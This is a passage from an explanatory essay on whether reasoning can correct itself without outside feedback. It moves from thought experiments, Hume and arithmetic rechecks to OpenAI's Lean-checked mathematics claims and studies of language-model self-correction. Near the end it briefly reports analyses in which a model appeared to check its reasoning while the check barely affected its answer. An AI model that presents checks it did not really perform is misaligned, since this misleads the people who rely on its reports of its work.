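Many people therefore held beliefs that contradicted each other. If a steadily moving train doesn't push you backwards, it can't leave a falling ball behind. But people who only worked through the problems kept their original answers. The people who changed their answers were those Bascandziev had asked to think about how the two sets were related, or had shown a written statement of what followed from the second set. They moved towards the correct answers on all four problems, though the average change was small.

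A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong without showing which. These participants could have resolved it by deciding that they would feel a push on a train after all. They may have chosen correctly because they were more confident about what they had felt on real trains, in which case past experience decided the matter. Bascandziev may also have helped, because the instruction to compare the answers said that the new problems were designed to improve understanding, which suggests that the new answers were the ones to trust.

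Bascandziev's larger study, *Thought Experiments as an Error Detection and Correction Tool* (2024), involved 1,149 people in two experiments. The more they reasoned about how the results were related, the more they revised their beliefs. Whether they imagined forces on their own bodies or on other objects affected both their answers and whether those answers changed their minds. An internal check therefore depends on which of several intuitions a person happens to consult.

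### Thinking adds no information

Information theory sets a limit on what any of these methods can achieve. Let W be some fact about the world, D everything the thinker has observed and stored, and T whatever the thinker works out from D. The mutual information I(W;D) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. One bit is enough to settle a fair coin toss. The data-processing inequality states that

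I(W;T) ≤ I(W;D)

T can't contain more information about W than T and D do together. Because T came from D, someone who already has D learns nothing more about W from T, so T and D together contain exactly as much information about W as D alone. T therefore can't contain more information about W than D does. The same holds if T includes random noise, like the scatter of the golfer's imagined swings.

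Suppose you think a road is as likely to be open as closed, and a friend who is right nine times out of ten says it is open. The report carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about the road. Thinking about it longer could make you feel certain, but nothing you concluded from it would carry more information about the road than the report did.

The inequality treats the thinker as able to take in everything D implies at once, so it doesn't rule out learning by thinking or settle Lombrozo's paradox. If a friend sets a four-digit padlock to a pair of two-digit primes, the smaller one first, and tells you only that their product is 8051, you have enough information to determine the code. By the standard measure you have no uncertainty left, even though you can't yet open the lock.

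The smaller prime can't be more than the square root of 8051, which is about 89.7. That leaves 20 candidates, or 4.3 bits of uncertainty if you consider them equally likely. The larger prime can't be more than 97, so the smaller one must be at least 8051 / 97, which is 83. That leaves only 83 and 89, or one bit of uncertainty. Since 89 doesn't divide 8051, the code is 8397. Thinking has removed all 4.3 bits of uncertainty, and you can now open the lock if your friend set it correctly. If your friend's hand slipped while setting it, the calculation would still give 8397, and you would find out only by trying the code.

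Some researchers have redefined information to take account of this. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Yilun Xu and colleagues measure how much a piece of data improves the predictions of someone limited to certain methods. For a person who can multiply but not factorise, the pair 83 and 97 contains more usable information than their product, 8051, so computation can create information in this sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, takes a related approach, dividing the information in data into structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and content that looks random to that observer. Neither proposal contradicts the inequality, because each measures something different.

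These measures fit Lombrozo's explanation of why minds need to learn by thinking. A thinker with unlimited time and memory would draw every conclusion as soon as it got the evidence. Real thinkers can't, and they don't know which conclusions they will need, so they work some of them out later. Doing so only gives them better access to D, which won't help if D is wrong about the world or contains no information about it.

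### When will the thesis be finished?

People sometimes have the information they need but simulate without using it. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis to predict when they would hand it in. The students also estimated when they would finish if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

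| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 |

On average, the students took about three weeks longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. Only about 30% finished by the date they had considered realistic.

The usual explanation is that people predict by imagining themselves carrying out the plan. They picture writing the introduction, running the analysis and printing the final copy, but leave out the week of flu and the supervisor who doesn't reply. Even a careful plan is likely to slip if it has many steps. If ten steps each have an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A run in which every step goes as expected is easy to imagine but probably won't happen, and imagining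 it again gives much the same date.

When Buehler and colleagues had participants think aloud while predicting how long a task would take, the participants talked mostly about their plans and seldom about how long similar work had taken them before. In another experiment, recalling past projects alone didn't stop people from underestimating the time they needed. The bias disappeared when they also had to connect those memories with the task in front of them.

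The students therefore remembered better information than they used in their predictions. In terms of the data-processing inequality, D included a record of earlier deadlines, but T was a story about the next one. They could have improved their forecasts by thinking, without new input, which supports Lombrozo's view that thinking can make stored information usable. But the record was useful only because it contained real completion dates. A student who had only imagined finishing a piece of work would have had nothing better to consult than the plan.

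### Surprised or confounded

The economist and historian of science Mary Morgan argued in *Experiments versus Models* (2005) that a model can surprise researchers, but an experiment can also confound them by producing a result that their existing theory can't explain. She attributed this difference to what each is made of, since a modeller builds an artificial world to represent the real one, while an experimenter brings part of the real world into the laboratory.

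Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows that a simulation can produce a surprising result even though its rules already imply it. Around 1970, he placed two kinds of coin on a board and moved any coin that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the rule required only a modest share of similar neighbours, the coins soon formed separate districts. Few people expect this, but anyone can explain it by following the moves. The model doesn't establish whether real neighbourhoods divide for the same reason.

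Morgan was writing about experiments, but observation can confound people too. In 1859, thirteen years after his success with Neptune, Le Verrier reported that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting by about 38 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allowed. He tried the explanation that had worked for Uranus and proposed an unseen body or bodies closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades for such a planet, which they called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. In 1915 Einstein showed that the extra shift, by then put at 43 seconds, followed from his new theory of gravity. Le Verrier could calculate where Mercury should be under Newton's laws, but he needed telescope observations to learn that it was somewhere else.

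## What checks a calculation?

If Le Verrier had made a mistake in applying Newton's laws to Mercury, the planet's motion might have been consistent with them all along. He couldn't have found the mistake with a telescope, which showed only where Mercury was, so he needed some other way to check the calculation.

Calculation is the hardest case for the strict claim. Suppose you guess that 67 × 8 is just under 500, then add 60 × 8 = 480 and 7 × 8 = 56 to get 536. You can now correct your guess without acting on anything outside your head. Unlike the golfer's expected and imagined landing points, the guess and the answer came from different processes, a quick estimate and a step-by-step method, so they could disagree.

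A defender of the claim could object that this compares one thought with another, not with reality. But the answer to 67 × 8 doesn't depend on facts about objects such as soup or golf balls, and getting it wrong is the kind of mistake Lewis thought people could correct just by thinking. However, the step-by-step method can also go wrong, and a person who rechecks their work uses the same mind that did it.

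### Hume's regress

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume accepted that the rules of arithmetic are certain, but noted that people make mistakes when they apply them. He therefore treated reason as a cause that usually produces truth, although other causes can interfere. How far to trust a sum then depends on how often you have got such sums right, which you can learn only from experience. Hume observed that mathematicians grow more confident in a new proof each time they go over it, and more confident still when their friends approve it.

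The regress begins when you ask how reliable you are. Suppose you are 95% sure of a sum. You could be wrong about that figure, so you need to judge how well you judge your own reliability, then assess that judgement too, and so on. Hume thought that each judgement adds a fresh doubt and that the doubts must eventually reduce the original confidence to nothing, because "no finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated *in infinitum*". If each judgement has a 95% chance of being right and we multiply the chances, the figure falls to about 0.49 after fourteen judgements.

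But 0.95¹⁴ is the probability that all fourteen judgements are right, and 536 can be the right answer even if you misjudge how well you assess your own reliability. You may also be either more or less reliable than you think. If you think you get 5% of such sums wrong, but the true figure could equally well be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%. Thomas Reid, a Scottish critic of Hume's, made a related point in 1785 when he compared the first judgement to a witness and the second to an inquiry into the witness's character, which may well strengthen the testimony.

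Hume's premise that endlessly repeated decreases must reduce confidence to nothing is also false. If the first doubt takes away 5% of your confidence, the next 0.5%, the next 0.05% and so on, your confidence will never fall below 94%.

Hume didn't expect anyone to stop believing in sums. He said the mind tires after a few steps and the remaining doubts don't affect it, which he took as evidence that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning. The replies don't refute his first step, though. Anyone can be wrong about a calculation, and an error rate like 5% has to come from a record of past mistakes, which the person must somehow have discovered.

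### Calculating and experimenting

Hume's account makes a calculation look rather like an experiment on yourself, in which you follow the procedure and see what comes out. Ludwig Wittgenstein resisted this comparison in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. An experiment can be carried out properly whatever its result, whereas getting the right result is part of what it means to carry out a calculation properly. Suppose a psychologist asks a tired student to multiply 67 by 8, and the student writes 534. The experiment on the student has succeeded, with 534 as its result, but the calculation has failed because 67 times 8 is 536.

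The rule fixes the right answer to a multiplication, so nobody treats an unusual answer as a discovery about numbers. This doesn't help the student, who has only the 534 to go on. Whether a particular person reached the right answer is an ordinary fact about that person, and Hume's question about reliability applies to it.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes someone who isn't sure when a train leaves and tries to check their memory by picturing the page of the timetable. He argues that the picture can't confirm the remembered time if nothing can test whether the picture is correct. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

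If a smudge makes it hard to tell whether one copy of a newspaper says that 500 or 800 people came to a meeting, a second copy will settle which number was printed, but no number of copies will reveal that the reporter miscounted.

### What a second run is worth

Rechecking a sum has the same strength and the same weakness. Suppose you get sums like 67 × 8 wrong 5% of the time, and that when you slip you are equally likely to arrive at any of ten wrong answers. You do the sum twice, and a slip on one run has nothing to do with a slip on the other. The probability that both runs are right is 0.95², or 0.9025. The probability that both are wrong and give the same answer is 0.05² × 0.1, or 0.00025. If the runs agree, the probability that they are wrong is therefore

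0.00025 / (0.9025 + 0.00025) ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. You have reduced a risk of 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3,600 without any external input.

Now suppose that four of the five percentage points come from facts you have misremembered. If you believe that 7 × 8 is 54, for example, both runs give the same answer, 534, because they contain the same mistake.

| | All errors are separate slips | Most errors come from a misremembered fact |
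|---|---|---|
| One run is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Two runs agree | 90% | 98% |
| Two runs that agree are wrong | 0.03% | 4% |

A third run that also agrees would reduce the risk in the first column to about 1 in 700,000, but would leave the risk in the second at about 4%. The second row is more worrying. People with a misremembered fact find that their runs agree more often, so anyone who judged a calculator by how often the rechecks agreed would prefer the one whose rechecks are worth less. (A language model that reviews its own answer can have the same problem, because the same training shaped the answer and the review.)

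You can get round this by using a different method. Doubling 67 three times gives 134, 268 and 536 without using 7 × 8. Since 536 differs from 534, you know there is a mistake but not where it is. Adding seven eights one at a time gives 56, which shows you which fact was false. As long as the second method's errors are unrelated to the first's and scatter over the same ten answers, the chance that two agreeing results are wrong returns to about 0.03%.

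An internal check can detect some errors in memory if the thinker knows more than one way to get to the answer. Multiplication facts all follow from counting, so someone who remembers one wrongly can usually correct it using the others. Someone who learned the pledge of allegiance wrongly at school can't do this, because nothing else in their memory implies what the next word should be. An internal check also can't detect a misreading of the question. Someone who reads 76 as 67 and multiplies it by 8 will get 536 by every method, and has to look at the page again to find the mistake.

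### The feeling of having made a mistake

People also catch mistakes without repeating the sum. In *Oops, scratch that!* (2016), Fernandez Cruz, Arango-Muñoz and Volz showed participants three numbers at a time and asked whether the middle one was the average of the other two. Participants then said whether they felt they had made an error. These feelings were strongly related to their actual errors.

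The task suits this kind of detection. Someone who hurriedly says yes to 12, 18 and 26 may realise a moment later that the average of 12 and 26 is 19, because they know how to calculate it, and see that this conflicts with their answer. But a person who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 has no such conflict to notice, and probably doesn't feel that anything is wrong.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that a similar feeling accompanies reasoning in general. Some thoughts lead to others without seeming to support them. He borrows the example of a highly strung man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. Conversely, a student can understand every line of a valid proof and still not see why one line follows from those before it.

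Philosophers disagree about what is missing in such cases. Paul Boghossian says that the thinker must take the conclusion to follow from the premises. If this means believing that it follows, that belief becomes one more premise, and the thinker has to see that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set. This threatens a regress much like Hume's, which Boghossian tries to avoid by saying that the belief stays in the background. Hilary Kornblith thinks that what matters in reasoning is the flexible use of information. Shea thinks this leaves no difference between a step that seems to follow and one that merely happens. He suggests that a feeling of reliability or unreliability attaches to the step. The thinker can be guided by this feeling without reflecting or even having the concept of validity. Psychologists have found that feelings of uncertainty about other mental processes make people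 more likely to stop and think or look for more information.

A feeling can end the regress in practice because people can rely on it without assessing it first. Whether they are right to rely on it depends on how reliably it occurs with good steps and not bad ones, and Shea accepts that people can have the feeling about an invalid inference.

Joëlle Proust's *How does metacognition work?* explains why such feelings are often reliable and sometimes not. In her view, the brain judges whether a thought is right by features of the processing, such as how soon the activity starts and how coherent it is, rather than by the thought's content. It adjusts its use of these cues according to how earlier attempts turned out. Replying to a reader, she adds that feedback from the environment has played a major role in this calibration. If she is right, even a feeling that arises entirely within the head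 depends on past feedback from the world.

These cues can mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who reason in a hurry may overlook something important and take the ease of their answer as a sign that it is correct. Its entry on metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) also reports evidence that people are more confident in answers they would be likely to give again. When people choose between two answers, their confidence and speed predict which answer most other people will choose, even when the majority is wrong. We would expect this from the second column of the table, because a misremembered fact comes to mind in the same form every time and so should feel at least as trustworthy as a true one.

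### Betting on proofs that haven't arrived

Someone halfway through a long calculation may already have a good idea of the result. Standard probability theory can't represent this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, as though the thinker had already finished every calculation. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It revises these probabilities daily while a separate process slowly produces proofs.

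"Logical Induction" defines good performance for a reasoner in terms of a market. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share that is worth a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer program could carry out reasonably quickly. The reasoner meets the criterion if none of them can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

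For example, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares at 30 cents in statements such as "the millionth digit of π is 7", for later and later digits. As far as anyone can tell, 7 turns up about a tenth of the time. A trader who sells one share in each statement receives 30 cents per share and pays out a dollar on about one share in ten, for an average profit of about 20 cents per share. The trader's gains would grow without limit if this continued for ever, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually lower the price to about 10 cents. Once it has a proof of what a particular digit is, it moves the price of that share towards a dollar or zero.

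Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion. Its probabilities settle down over time, approach 1 for statements that can be proved and 0 for those that can be refuted, and become consistent with one another in the limit. It can also learn to recognise a pattern of true statements well before their proofs arrive. (Bets that exploit inconsistent prices also underlie some tests of forecasts about the world.)

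This is the comparison loop without any external input. The price is the expectation and the proof is the result. They come from different processes, as your guess and your step-by-step answer did for 67 × 8.

The criterion doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular day, so a reasoner could meet it and still be badly wrong about its first million statements. The program in the paper is also far too slow for practical use. Statements that can be neither proved nor refuted keep a probability between 0 and 1 forever, and there is no result to score it against. The reasoner also depends on the proofs being correct. If the process that produces them used a faulty rule, the reasoner would get better at predicting faulty results.

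### Beads, paper and other people

Few people do long calculations entirely in their heads. In *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, the philosopher Wade Munroe (2023) argues that the tools they use can be part of the calculation itself. His main example is the soroban, a Japanese abacus with a column of beads for each digit. A bead counts when you push it to the dividing bar. In the units column, the one upper bead is worth five and each of the four lower beads is worth one. The other columns work the same way for tens, hundreds and so on.

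To finish 67 × 8 on a soroban, you set the beads to 480 and add 56. This leaves the upper bead in the hundreds column, three lower beads in the tens, and the upper bead and one lower bead in the units, which makes 536. On Munroe's view, you added the numbers by moving the beads, rather than adding them in your head and storing the answer on the beads.

People with enough training can calculate with an imagined abacus as they would with a real one. Munroe argues that the imagined and real beads represent the same numbers and follow the same rules. If moving imagined beads can give someone a reason to believe the answer, moving real beads can too.

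This is awkward for the strict claim. Moving a real bead is an external action whose effect you can see, so it meets all three conditions. But someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get 534 with either real or imagined beads. Real beads stay where you put them while you attend to the next step, whereas imagined ones take up working memory, the small amount of information a mind can keep active at once. Real beads should therefore reduce slips, but they can't correct a false fact that the user already believes.

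Writing a calculation down also keeps a fixed record of it, which somebody else can check. If one person believes that 7 × 8 is 54, a second is unlikely to make the same mistake unless both learned it from the same faulty table. Hume observed that merchants don't rely only on the skill of their accountants, because the structure of the accounts gives extra security. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records each transaction in two places, and the totals must match. This catches an amount copied wrongly in one place, but if the clerk entered a £67 payment as £76 in both, somebody has to look at the receipt to find the mistake.

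### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians can now hand much of this work to a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether a step feels right to anyone. The best-known system is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. People still have to trust the checker, so Hume could ask who checks that. But the code that does the checking is fairly small, and other people can write their own versions and run the same proof through them. Two versions with unrelated bugs would seldom accept the same false proof.

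A proof checker can't detect whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and the system defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. A programmer could describe a bank balance as a natural number, define each new balance as the old one minus the withdrawal, and obtain a valid proof that no balance ever falls below zero, even if some customers were overdrawn.

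### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had produced them in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI had set a stricter standard for an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Every result in it came with a Lean proof, although the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean.

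The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two used. Finding the three papers consistent with one another would have given a reader no more reason to trust them than getting 534 twice gives someone to trust that answer. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another fourteen, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

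Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found them. A later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

That article, from the end of November, is the latest account of the manuscripts' status. It reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, roughly 215 had no formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals out of 722 are a poor measure of how many do, because few people had read the manuscripts closely by then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College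 London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

The number of problems attempted matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 340 of the 4,000 problems and produced flawed proofs for the rest, and that a reviewer rejected 99% of the flawed ones. About 37 would still get through, so nearly a tenth of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model had failed to solve, which would help readers judge how far to trust a reported success.

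### A valid proof of something else

In September, OpenAI said it had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, don't always have well-behaved solutions. Whether they do is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI published a written proof and Lean code that was supposed to formalise it.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the written proof with the Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), they report that the written proof makes stronger statements than the code proves, and they examine an estimate in one of the proof's lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a theorem). The Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to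 notice the mismatch, and OpenAI has confirmed it.

This may not affect the main result. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who want to understand why the result holds have been reading the written version, which nobody has formally checked. They may end up following each line of the proof without seeing why it leads to the next.

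Even if the text and code matched perfectly, they might address a different problem from the one people meant. Joseph Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize, but only by using a controversial loophole.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement on 26 October that it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five physicists took charge of the material and later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the problem's official description excludes unless the solver also proves further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but anyone can check this objection by comparing the code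 with the description. Lean can't make that comparison because the description is in English.

OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of a "completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, on the same blog, objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. If so, the proof could be correct and still describe particles unlike the ones that exist.

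The Navier–Stokes equations don't exactly describe real fluids, because they treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of separate molecules. If OpenAI's proof is correct, part of a fluid that obeyed them could at some moment move infinitely fast, which is impossible in nature. As Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* points out, this wouldn't change how water moves in a pipe. It would mean that the assumption of a continuous fluid can fail. Engineers have long used the equations to design aircraft wings without waiting for a proof, and they test those designs in wind tunnels.

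## Can an AI system correct its reasoning without an outside signal?

A language model (an AI system that reads and produces text) can reread its own answer. In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, reviews the answer for problems, and then answers again with the review in its input. Nobody tells it whether the first answer was right, and it has no calculator, search engine or new data. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

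Self-correction worked in one of the researchers' examples. Christina is inviting 16 friends to a party and buys 0.75 gift bags per guest, at $2 each, because a quarter of them won't come. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 subtracted the missing guests twice and answered $18. When the researchers told it to find problems with its answer, it corrected the total to $24. In another example, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. The model's first answer, $75, was right, but the same instruction led it to report a nonexistent mistake and change the answer to a wrong one.

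Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, the more capable GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

### Comparing internal and external checks

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compares results like these with results from models that had outside help. The survey's figures come from older experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show what current models can do.

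| Task and model | First answer | After the model's own review | With outside help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% | The correct answer decides when to stop |
| Everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% | The correct answer decides when to stop |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | 16% | 2% | 38% | A program reports right or wrong |
| Block stacking, GPT-4 | 40% | 55% | 87% | A program names the first error |
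| Code repair, GPT-4 | not given | 33.3% | 52.6% | A programmer explains the fault |

In graph colouring, the model must colour a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, it must plan a series of moves to rearrange blocks.

The figures in the first four rows match the original papers, but the survey's table doesn't mention that the third and fourth rows use different kinds of help. Both rows come from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). When the program reported only whether a block-stacking plan was right or wrong, GPT-4 reached 60%, not much better than the 55% it reached by reviewing its own plans. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), the source for the last row, reports that feedback from an experienced programmer led to 1.58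 times as many repaired programs as GPT-4's own feedback, which fits the survey's two percentages. The programs had already failed a test, so even GPT-4's own feedback started from an outside signal.

The help in the first two rows was also unusual, because the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options, and GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong on 24.2% of them. If it had then guessed blindly among the other four options, without repeating itself, two more attempts would have found the right one half the time. That would have raised its score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved. The gain could therefore have come almost entirely from extra guesses and someone stopping the model when it was right. Huang and colleagues note that there is little reason to ask a model for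 an answer you already have.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Many people expected self-correction to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Finding a valid colouring of a graph can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at whether the two ends of each connection have different colours. A model that fails to find a solution might still recognise one.

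Stechly and colleagues doubted that checking an answer is easier for a language model than solving the problem. The comparison depends on how many steps a correct procedure needs, and a language model may not be following a procedure at all. It may be recalling something similar from its training, in which case the number of steps doesn't matter much.

GPT-4 judged 500 colourings. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones and accepted 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. It was right 72.4% of the time, less often than a program that rejected every colouring, which would have been right 76.4% of the time.

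These rates explain why its own review was so harmful. About 16% of GPT-4's first colourings were correct. If it approves 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of incorrect ones, the probability that an approved colouring is correct is

(0.16 × 0.042) / (0.16 × 0.042 + 0.84 × 0.065) ≈ 0.11

so approval is no reason to trust a colouring. In the experiment, the model rejected most of its good answers and went on producing worse ones until it reached the limit of 15 rounds.

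The same model approved about 85% of correct block-stacking plans and 19% of incorrect ones. If 40% of the plans are correct before review, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.75 that an approved plan is correct. This review was informative enough to improve the results.

Stechly and colleagues also tested a disguised version of the block problem, with the same structure but different words, and GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. A procedure for checking plans would have worked equally well with either vocabulary. The result suggests that GPT-4 was relying on familiar descriptions of blocks, rather than simply finding plans easier to follow than colourings.

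They also tried removing the feedback and asking the same question up to 15 times, while a program checked each answer. This solved 40% of the colouring problems, slightly more than the 38% solved with right-or-wrong feedback. They concluded that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. That seems right for colouring. In block stacking, though, repeated guessing solved 68% of the problems and naming the first error solved 87%, so telling the model where it had gone wrong helped.

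### When should a model trust its second answer?

More recent evidence is more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 models with publicly available weights on GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

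Some of the changes were very large. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B went from 56.1% to 83.7%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 81.7% to 40.4%.

Zhang separates two effects that a single accuracy figure hides. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − A)R − AH

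The same revision procedure can raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong model's, because the strong model starts with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that revision could make wrong.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
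| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The smaller one was more than three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. If it had started at 89.3% and changed answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen by about 13 points.

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when A = R / (R + H), where A is the model's initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and H is the share of right answers it makes wrong. For the larger model, this break-even accuracy is about 87%. The formula shows why GPT-4 had so little room to improve on GSM8K. At 95.5% accuracy, even a model that corrects half of its mistakes becomes less accurate overall if it changes more than about 2.4% of its right answers to wrong ones.

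The model's large gain on GSM8K may have come from recovering from a poor first attempt rather than from correcting a mistake in reasoning, because 17.4% is a very low score on school arithmetic. Huang and colleagues found a clear case of this. In an earlier experiment, researchers had asked models to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, without clearly saying that all of them had to appear. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test, review raised the share of concepts included from 53% to 61%. When they stated the requirement at the start, the first attempt reached 82%, and review lowered it to 75%.

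Zhang also trained a small program, called a gate, to decide from a model's first answer whether the model should revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% when every first answer was kept, 72.3% when every answer was revised, and 86.0% with the gate. But for Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, the gate left accuracy at 56.1%, missing the whole 27.6-point gain from revising. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that training and test questions were always kept apart. The study also didn't test the leading commercial models.

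The gate needs no outside signal while it is running, but Zhang had to train it on questions with known answers.

### Who taught the checker?

The same distinction matters for models trained to check themselves. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Each model attempted problems from a large set of mathematics questions with known answers, and a simple program labelled each attempt right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The model then judged its own attempts and was rewarded when its judgement matched the label.

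"Self-verify" therefore describes whose answers the model judged. The standard of correctness came from outside, through the reference answers.

Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which rewarded the model for solving the problems. They then measured how accurately each model judged solutions written by a different model.

| Size of model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
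|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the two smaller models, learning to solve problems barely improved judgement or made it worse. Chen and colleagues describe this as a persistent gap between the two skills, but in the largest model the results of the two kinds of training differed by less than a point, so a gap found in small models may not exist in much larger ones.

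Training models to judge also helped them solve problems. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the models trained to judge scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve. The largest model trained to judge also used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers as its counterpart trained to solve.

Once trained, such a model can review an answer without a reference answer, and its judgement has some value. Proust gives a similar account of feelings of certainty, which arise inside the head but depend on past feedback. Newer "reasoning" models have improved at self-correction, but developers train many of them on mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check the result, so their success doesn't show that a model could have learned to check itself without any outside signal. Some of the checking may also not be real, since Chen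 and colleagues cite analyses in which a model appeared to check its reasoning but the check had little effect on its final answer.

### Many answers from one model

A model can also compare several of its own answers. Because it chooses its words partly at random, it can answer the same question differently each time, and the most common answer is often better than a single one. Huang and colleagues compared this method with a debate between three copies of GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, while a vote among nine separately produced responses reached 88.2%. Voting seems to work better when the answers are produced independently.

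Taking a majority vote among a model's answers strengthens whichever tendency the model already has. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model answers it eleven times independently. The majority is right about 75% of the time if each answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

In practice the answers aren't fully independent, because they come from the same training. Cai and colleagues give a formula for the average of K samples that are all correlated with one another to the same degree, ρ. They are worth about

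K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)
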